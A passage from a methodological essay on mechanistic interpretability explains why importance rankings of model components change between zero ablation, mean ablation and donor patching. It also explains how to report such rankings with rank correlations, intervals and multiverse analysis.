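A component can also score low under zero ablation because it contributes little on the chosen receiver. Component C is an example. Nothing compensates for its loss, and no foreign vector disturbs later layers.

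If the component's zero scores are low on both prompts, the additive equation can't produce a high donor score. A high donor score in this case may mean that other components compensate for a missing output but not for a misleading one. To test this, the researcher can zero the component again while holding later components at their intact outputs. If the logit difference drops more than before, that is evidence of compensation.

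Redundant components can also mask one another's effects, so testing them requires removing several together. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) does this for sign errors in mathematics. Removing any single attention head reduced the lead of the sign the model wrote by at most 0.46 logits, and removing any single MLP layer reduced it by at most 0.63 in every model except Llama. Removing the identified MLP layers together reduced the lead by 0.9 to 7.1 logits in three of five models, which was larger than the reductions from 40 matched random sets of five layers.

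The random sets rule out the possibility that removing any five layers would do the same damage. But a large joint effect can occur without redundancy, since five separate reductions of 0.63 would add up to 3.15. The evidence for redundancy is a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects in the same model. In Phi, another of the models, neither single nor joint removal had much effect, so the procedure gave no explanation for that model.

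A high donor score may instead mean that any unfamiliar vector disrupts later layers. For example, Guo and colleagues patched the first MLP layer from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" into "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", and the correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from first place to 95th. The fall alone doesn't show that the model treats the prompt as a question about a place. It would be better evidence if this patch raised the probability of place names more than the same patch from an unrelated prompt did.

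A regression can test the direction of the change over many pairs. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) applies one to a model that predicts the redshift of galaxies, a measure of how far their light has shifted towards longer wavelengths. Zeroing one of its heads would insert values that the head never takes on real inputs, so the researchers patch the head between galaxies whose measured redshifts differ by at most 0.005. They compare two quantities for each pair:

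$$\Delta z_{\text{pred}} = z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{receiver}}, \qquad \Delta z_{\text{gap}} = z_{\text{donor}} - z_{\text{receiver}}.$$

All the values on the right are the model's predictions. If we regress the first quantity on the second, a slope near 1 would mean that the head transfers nearly all of the difference between the predictions. Large changes with a slope near zero would suggest that the patch disturbs the prediction without transferring that difference. Patching 320 galaxies with their own head outputs reproduced every prediction exactly, which rules out an error in the copying procedure.

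Even a clear shift towards the donor's answer doesn't show what information the patch carried. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, residual-stream patches from layer 51 onwards made the model output the donor's symbol because they copied a nearly finished computation, rather than the hidden variable under study. Donors with a different value of the variable but the same answer as the original prompt can help distinguish these two explanations.

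#### High under zero ablation, low under donor patching

This pattern fits a component that writes a large, nearly constant vector, or one that carries information common to both prompts, such as the topic of the sentence. Mean ablation over a varied set of prompts separates these cases because it preserves a constant but removes information about the topic. A donor prompt on a different topic can then test the second explanation directly.

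The constant outputs of two heads may also cancel. Suppose one head adds 100 along a direction in the residual stream on every input and another subtracts 100. Zeroing either head alone disrupts the network, but zeroing both has no effect, and neither does patching either head from any donor. Each head therefore ranks high under zero ablation, although the pair contributes nothing.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) guards against this kind of error when it splits a model's weights into components. It requires every subset that includes the important components to reproduce the output, not just the subset with all the unimportant ones removed. During training, each unimportant component is scaled by a factor between 0 and 1. Some factors are random, and gradient ascent selects others to damage the output as much as possible. If two components can be removed only as a pair, they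 fail this test but would pass one that always removes them together.

#### The same position in both rankings

A component that ranks high under both interventions doesn't necessarily carry the contrasted information. In factual recall, the first MLP layer ranks high under both by the squared score, but its effects may only reflect the identity of the prompt's last word.

A component that ranks low under both methods may have no role in the task, or it may be a backup that becomes important only after other components are removed. Ablating the suspected primary components first can reveal a backup, as it did for some heads in the IOI circuit. The donor and receiver may also share the relevant information, so a different donor could raise the patching score. But zero ablation would usually detect such a component unless its contribution on the receiver was small or other components compensated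 for its loss.

### Is one replacement right?

Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation best measures a component's importance, which they define by how well the model could have performed on a task without it. Donor patching doesn't measure this, because the donor's activation may still carry useful information about the receiver. They also object that researchers have to design donors separately for every task, which is subjective and may be impossible for general behaviours.

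Guo and colleagues treat the difference between two replacements as the informative quantity. They describe donor patching as ranking components by contribution and zero ablation as ranking them by fragility. If each score has an unobservable error of at most $B$, $|\delta|$ must exceed $2B$ for the sign of $\delta$ to identify the larger of the varying and constant parts. For the first MLP layer in factual recall, $\delta$ is 0.103, so the sign is informative only if $B$ is below about 0.05, even before allowing for sampling error. For MLP layer 11, $\delta$ is −0.007, so $B$ must be below 0.0035.

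Heimersheim and Nanda choose the intervention according to the question. Ablating an activation tests all the information it carries at once, whereas patching from a matched donor tests one kind. They still recommend patching over ablation in most situations, and they see no special meaning in an activation of zero.

Zero ablation can measure exactly what happens when a component is switched off and still be a poor substitute for patching. Park and colleagues zero heads to switch them off, and treat a change in performance as strong causal evidence that the heads belong to a reasoning circuit. They don't defend zero as the best baseline in general, and they call ablation "a proxy for more complex patching experiments".

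In their experiments, zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score to 0% on all four reasoning benchmarks. The model needs those heads to function, but the collapse doesn't show that they perform reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.0% on AIME'24 with trivia heads zeroed and 40.0% intact.

*A04 — Woodward Interventionism* applies a stricter standard from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. An intervention should change the outcome only through its target, and the causal relationship should hold over a range of interventions (invariance). The page treats high variance in a component's rank across methods as a violation of invariance, but adds that the variance can't show which method is right.

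Rank variance alone doesn't show such a violation. In the additive example, A ranks first under zero ablation but third under mean ablation and donor patching, which gives a variance of 0.89. Yet the causal relationship is the same under all three interventions. They move A by different amounts, but each unit of change in A's contribution changes the output by one unit. The change in rank therefore rules out an unqualified claim that A is the most important component, but not a claim about how the output depends on A.

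In Khemais's terms, the gap between patching and ablation is a dissociation between two operations, rather than an error in two estimates of one quantity. The Woodward argument is compatible with this as long as one relationship predicts both effects. The dissociation becomes a serious objection to that argument when the additive equation fails, because a component's effect then depends on the replacement or on the state of the other components. Guo and colleagues' interpretation has the same weakness, since their formulas assume that the output responds almost linearly to both replacements.

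Much of the dispute is therefore about what question "importance" is meant to answer. Li and Janson argue that an intervention should remove the information that donor and receiver share, since the removal is otherwise incomplete, while Heimersheim and Nanda would keep that information as a control so that a researcher can isolate one difference. More accurate measurements wouldn't settle this disagreement, but stating the question would often make it clear which intervention to use.

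### The precedent in input attribution

Researchers had a similar dispute about methods that score the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image. One of these methods, integrated gradients, multiplies the difference between a pixel and its baseline value by the average gradient along a straight line between them:

$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x_i') \times \text{average gradient}_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the pixel's value and $x_i'$ is its baseline. Park and colleagues use the same product to score connections inside a language model, with activations from a corrupted prompt as the baseline. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee pointed out in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) that a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero, even if the model relies on them. Other baselines reflect different assumptions about what it means for a pixel to be missing. Similarly,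 donor patching gives a score of zero to components that write the same vector on both prompts, even if the model relies on them.

Krishna, Han and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that popular explanation methods often differed in which features they ranked as most important and in what order, and that practitioners had no agreed way to resolve these differences.

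Replacing a pixel with black is only partly comparable to zeroing an internal component, because a black pixel is still an ordinary input value, whereas a zero vector removes the component's entire contribution to the residual stream. Li and Janson note that internal components often determine one another's values. A component linked to others in this way can therefore change rank because its replacement contradicts their values, as well as because of the baseline.

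## How should an importance ranking be reported when the order changes?

Readers can interpret a changed order only if they know exactly which interventions produced it. The fullest checklist comes from work on circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe an ablation by six choices:

- Granularity: how finely the researcher divides the network, for example into layers, attention heads or single neurons.
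- Component type: whether every later component receives the new value (a node), only one of them does (an edge), or the value follows a single path from input to output (a branch).
- Value: zero, a mean, noise or an activation from another input.
- Token positions: all of them, or only specific ones.
- Direction: damaging a clean run or restoring a corrupted one.
- Set: the circuit itself or everything outside it.

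They compared seven earlier studies, including those by Vig and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, and no two had made the same six choices.

### How far circuit scores moved

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the heads outside their IOI circuit and found that the model kept 87% of its logit difference, a kind of score called faithfulness. Miller and colleagues later kept the circuit the same and varied the method.

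| Change to the method | Effect on the circuit's faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Insert activations from single sentences instead of means | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the means over more sentences | Higher |
| Average the percentages of individual prompts | Much higher |

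Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. If Wang and colleagues had gotten such scores, they would have been much less confident in their circuit and might have chosen different connections.

The last row concerns only arithmetic. Suppose the intact model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the ablated model has 3 and 0.5. Dividing the ablated model's average by the intact model's average gives 85%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages (75% and 500%) gives 288%. A prompt on which the intact model has almost no preference can dominate the average of percentages. In the IOI data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

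The lowest possible score can also depend on the intervention. In one task, Pythia-2.8B predicted which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model reduced its accuracy to about 33%, which is chance. Inserting activations from a prompt about another athlete reduced it to 0%, because that athlete always played a different sport. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ran one benchmark with both donor activations and zeros, and rescaled one measure because its floor under zero ablation was about 0.5 instead of 0. Some gradient-based methods that did well with donor activations did much worse with zeros, and a benchmark using only one of the two would not have shown this.

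The correct circuit can depend on the intervention even when the model's program is known in advance. Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection in it carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection, but it can be left out under resample ablation, because an activation from another input preserves the positions. Three automatic search methods based on resample ablation recovered the circuit perfectly when resample ablation defined the correct answer, but made errors when zero ablation defined it.

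### Describing the ranking

These results concern circuits. For a ranking, the set always contains a single component, but the other five choices still apply, and readers need some further details. The last column describes an invented study of six heads, H1 to H6.

| Item | What to state | Invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity and component type | What counts as one component, and which later components receive the new value | Attention heads; all later components |
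| Value | Every replacement tested | Zero; donor activation |
| Token positions | Where the replacement happens | Final token |
| Direction | Which run the researcher changes | The clean run, for both replacements |
| Donor distribution | How donors differ from receivers | Receivers repeat the first name, donors the second |
| Output measure | The exact quantity | Logit of the receiver's correct name minus the other name's |
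| Sign and summary | How effects combine across prompts | Average fall, largest first |
| Number of pairs | Prompt pairs, and models if more than one | 200 pairs, one model |

The number of pairs is easy to confuse with the number of components. *reward-lens* ranked 64 layers of a reward model by direct contribution to the reward and by noising. For helpfulness, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was −0.445 (p = 0.0002). That p-value treats the 64 layers as the sample, but all the scores came from a single pair of answers, so it doesn't show whether another pair would give a similar result. *reward-lens* warns that these figures are point estimates.

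If donor and receiver have different lengths, the paper should also explain how their positions correspond. *reward-lens* copies activations position by position until the shorter input ends, so a component can receive a vector computed for a different word.

For mean ablation, readers need to know whether the reference set includes the receiver. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) tested this on a model of the fruit fly's visual system, where he could intervene on 604 classes of connection between cell types. Averaging a connection's activity over the test film puts information about that film back into the network. When he took the averages from other films instead, about four of the 20 highest-ranked connections changed.

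A ranking based on a combined score should also show the individual scores. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* sorts components by the mean of their noising and denoising scores, so a component with scores of 0.5 and 0.1 would tie with one that scores 0.3 in both directions.

### Choosing the primary intervention first

Two replacement values, two output measures and two ways of averaging give eight rankings. A researcher who sees all eight before choosing can pick the one that puts a favoured component first. Choosing a primary intervention in advance and reporting the others as checks prevents this. If the primary intervention turns out to be flawed, the researcher can switch to another, but should say why and publish both results.

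Dhawan wrote down his directional predictions and criteria before the corresponding analyses and reports the predictions that failed. For example, he expected at least 35 of 50 trained models to reproduce a fly's response to a stationary pattern, but only three did for either version of the pattern. He didn't register the predictions with an outside body, so readers have to trust his account that they came before the analyses.

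The primary intervention should match the intended use of the ranking. For pruning, zero ablation at every token has the same effect as deleting a component. If an engineer can add the component's average output to a bias, mean ablation is a better match. Either ranking provides only candidates for removal. Pruning removes many components together, so the engineer still has to test the smaller model.

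Which replacement activation to use depends on what the researcher wants to explain. For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the explanation should include how the model decides to output a name at all, and mean ablation if it takes that decision for granted. Using a donor prompt with the two names' roles swapped narrows the question further, to how the model chooses between those names.

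Donor patching is a closer match than zero ablation for choosing a site to edit, since an edit also replaces one piece of content with another. *Beyond Importance* suggests components that respond more to donor activations than to zeros as targets for editing facts, but it doesn't test any edits. A ranking can shorten the list of sites, though the researcher must still try the edit and check its effect on unrelated prompts.

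### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Besides Spearman's correlation, which uses the squared differences between a component's two ranks, two other statistics are common. Kendall's correlation counts the pairs of components that keep their order ($P$) and the pairs that reverse it ($Q$). For $n$ components without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Both correlations equal 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the first $k$ components that the two lists have in common, regardless of order.

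The first two rows below give the invented study's ranks under zero ablation and donor patching. The third gives ranks, also invented, from a different set of donors.

| Ranking | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | H5 | H6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Donor patching | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Donor patching, other donors | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The squared rank differences between the first two rows are 9, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 20. Spearman's correlation, by the formula given earlier, is 1 − (6 × 20)/(6 × 35) = 0.43. Of the 15 pairs of heads, 10 keep their order and 5 reverse it, so Kendall's correlation is (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. The top three are H1, H2 and H3 under zero ablation and H2, H3 and H5 under donor patching, so the two lists share two heads. H1 falls from first to fourth.

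Comparing the first row with the third also gives a Spearman correlation of 0.43, a Kendall correlation of 0.33 and two shared heads in the top three, but this time H1 stays first and H3 falls from third to last. These statistics alone don't show whether the top head changed, so a paper should print the two rankings side by side.

Different statistics can also give different results on the same data, as they did for the heads of Llama-3.1-70B in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*. For one reward model in *reward-lens*, the Pearson correlation between the sizes of the scores was 0.42 (p = 0.0005), while Spearman's rank correlation was 0.125 (p = 0.33). The paper attributes such differences to a few extreme components.

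Dhawan reports an even larger contrast. He used gradients to estimate the effect of zeroing each connection, then compared these estimates with the measured effects of mean replacement. The average Spearman correlation was 0.126, but a connection from the measured top 20 had a 93% chance of ranking above one from outside it in the estimates. The correlation was still only 0.132 among connections from the measured top 100, so the hundreds of connections with effects near zero, whose order Dhawan declines to interpret, can't fully explain the low value. Estimates designed for mean replacement had a correlation of 0.783 in that group of 100.

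With more than two interventions, the researcher can also report the components that rank in the top $k$ under all of them, which Dhawan calls the stable core. Across zero, mean and counterfactual replacement, the stable core averaged 6.6 of the top 20 connections for one behaviour and 5.3 for the other. Three random lists of 20 from the 604 connections would share about 0.02 connections on average, so the agreement is far above chance, but most of each top 20 still depends on the intervention.

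### Rank intervals and the results table

The paired bootstrap from the previous section can also show how precisely the data determine each rank. A component's rank interval is the middle 95% of its ranks over many draws. *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties in high-dimensional data* (2021) describes 1,000 draws as typical and usually sufficient, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* also uses 1,000.

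Dhawan ran every intervention three times because calculations on graphics processors can vary slightly. The top 20 was the same each time. This rules out numerical noise as the cause of a change in the top 20, but it doesn't show how the list would vary with other films.

Separate 95% intervals are also less reliable as a group. With 156 components, about eight would miss the true rank even if each had exactly 95% coverage. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) use pairwise comparisons to construct simultaneous intervals, which together contain all the true ranks with high probability. Among six components, if two clearly beat a given component and it clearly beats one other, its interval runs from third to fifth. The same method can select a top-$k$ set that allows for this uncertainty.

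The results table for the invented study might look like this, with separate 95% rank intervals in brackets.

| Head | Fall in logit difference, zero | Rank, zero | Fall in logit difference, donor | Rank, donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 2.40 | 1 (1–1) | 0.70 | 4 (4–4) |
| H2 | 1.10 | 2 (2–3) | 3.10 | 1 (1–1) |
| H3 | 0.95 | 3 (2–3) | 1.90 | 2 (2–3) |
| H4 | 0.60 | 4 (4–5) | 0.30 | 6 (5–6) |
| H5 | 0.55 | 5 (4–5) | 1.40 | 3 (2–3) |
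| H6 | 0.10 | 6 (6–6) | 0.35 | 5 (5–6) |

Five pairs of heads reverse their order, but the data support only three of these reversals: H1 with H2, H1 with H3, and H1 with H5. In the other two pairs, the scores are too close to order the heads reliably, under zero ablation for H4 and H5 and under donor patching for H4 and H6. The table should include the scores because ranks don't show how far apart the heads are. Under zero ablation, H1 leads H2 by 1.30, while H4 leads H5 by 0.05.

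### Wording the claim

The table supports some claims that hold under both interventions. For example, a paper could write:

> H2 and H3 affected the logit difference more than H4 did, both when we zeroed each head's output at the final token and when we patched it from sentences that repeat the other name.

Where the order changes, the claim should name the intervention for each position:

> Zeroing H1 lowered the logit difference most. When we patched from sentences that repeat the other name, H2 had the largest effect and H1 ranked fourth.

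An explanation, such as H1 writing nearly the same vector on every prompt, needs the further tests described in the previous section.

If the researcher ran only zero ablation, the paper should say what remains unknown:

> Zeroing H1 lowered the logit difference more than zeroing any other head. We did not patch from donors, so we do not know which head contributes most to the choice between the names.

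Similarly, a study that used only donor patching would report that H2 had the largest effect for this contrast and that the effect of removing each head is unknown. Khemais's construction showed that a low score under one intervention doesn't justify calling a component unimportant.

Even when two interventions agree, the result may not hold in other models with the same design. In Dhawan's study, the same search for a small set of cell types that preserved motion tuning succeeded in 25 of 50 trained versions of the fly model. He concludes that a claim should name the trained model as well as the intervention.

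### When several choices vary together

Other fields have developed multiverse analysis for this problem, in which the analyst runs every plausible combination of choices and reports all the results. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) adds a method called DECIDE that measures how much each choice matters. It calculates the variance in results among analyses that differ only in that choice, then averages this variance over all combinations of the other choices to get the choice's total effect. Averaging the results over the other choices first, and then calculating the variance, gives the choice's main effect, which excludes interactions with other choices.

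The first MLP layer's rank in factual recall is a small multiverse with one result missing.

| Replacement | Rank by squared change | Rank by average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Donor activation | 1 | Not reported |
| Zero | 1 | 9 |

If the missing rank were 9, the total effect would be 0 for the replacement and 16 for the summary, so the summary alone would explain the change. If the missing rank were 1, each choice would have a total effect of 8 and a main effect of 4. The layer would then fall to ninth only when the researcher used both zero ablation and the average drop.

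Interactions like this occur in real analyses. Rewolinski and colleagues compared seven analysis choices in a much-debated study of whether hurricanes with female names are deadlier. The choice of whether to take the logarithm of storm damage ranked third by total effect but last by main effect, because it mattered almost entirely in combination with other choices.

They also distinguish typical influence from worst-case influence. In an artificial example with twelve choices, one choice ranked last by average variance but first by the largest change it could cause. They regard both rankings as correct answers to different questions. This suggests reporting a component's lowest rank across the interventions as well as its average rank.

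*A04 — Woodward Interventionism* gives a simpler summary, the misalignment score, which is the variance of a component's rank across ablation methods. This score doesn't show the direction of the change, since a fall from first to fourth and a rise from fourth to first both produce 2.25. All such measures also depend on which methods the researcher includes, so adding an implausible baseline can make a ranking look more fragile than it is.

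### The objection from cost

Running every baseline can take a lot of compute. Testing a single intervention on 156 components and 500 pairs takes 78,000 patched runs. *reward-lens* reports that noising all 64 layers of a reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about 30 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. If that figure is for one pair of answers, as it appears to be, 200 pairs would take about 100 hours.

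Zero ablation and one well-chosen donor set are enough to reveal many changes in order, so a report doesn't need every baseline. Researchers can reserve mean ablation for the components whose ranks differ. Rewolinski and colleagues cite work suggesting that a small set of well-justified analyses often gives clearer results than a huge multiverse analysis. They also note that running every combination may be infeasible when each one is resource-intensive.

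A researcher can also test two interventions with little more compute than one by using half as many pairs for each. This makes each standard error about 41% larger, but it is often worthwhile because a second intervention can reveal a disagreement that adding pairs under the first cannot. If the intervals become too wide to order the leading components, the researcher can run more pairs for those components alone.

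Gradient-based estimates can reduce computation further by producing a shortlist. *When Attribution Patching Lies* counts one backward pass per head and prompt for attribution patching and two for its standard second-order correction. The estimate has to match the intervention. The shortlist should be longer than the final list because, in Dhawan's tests, even the best-matched estimates placed only about 13 of the true top 20 connections in their own top 20. It should also combine the leading candidates under both interventions, since a list made for zero ablation could omit a component that only donor patching would reveal. Testing 40 candidates exactly under two interventions would take 40,000 patched runs for 500 pairs, compared with 156,000 for all 156 components.

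Better software also makes it easier to run a second intervention. Miller and colleagues released AutoCircuit, a library that supports zero, mean and resample ablation, and found it much faster than an earlier tool on a small two-layer model. If a second intervention still isn't feasible, the researcher can publish the one ranking and limit the claim to the intervention used.
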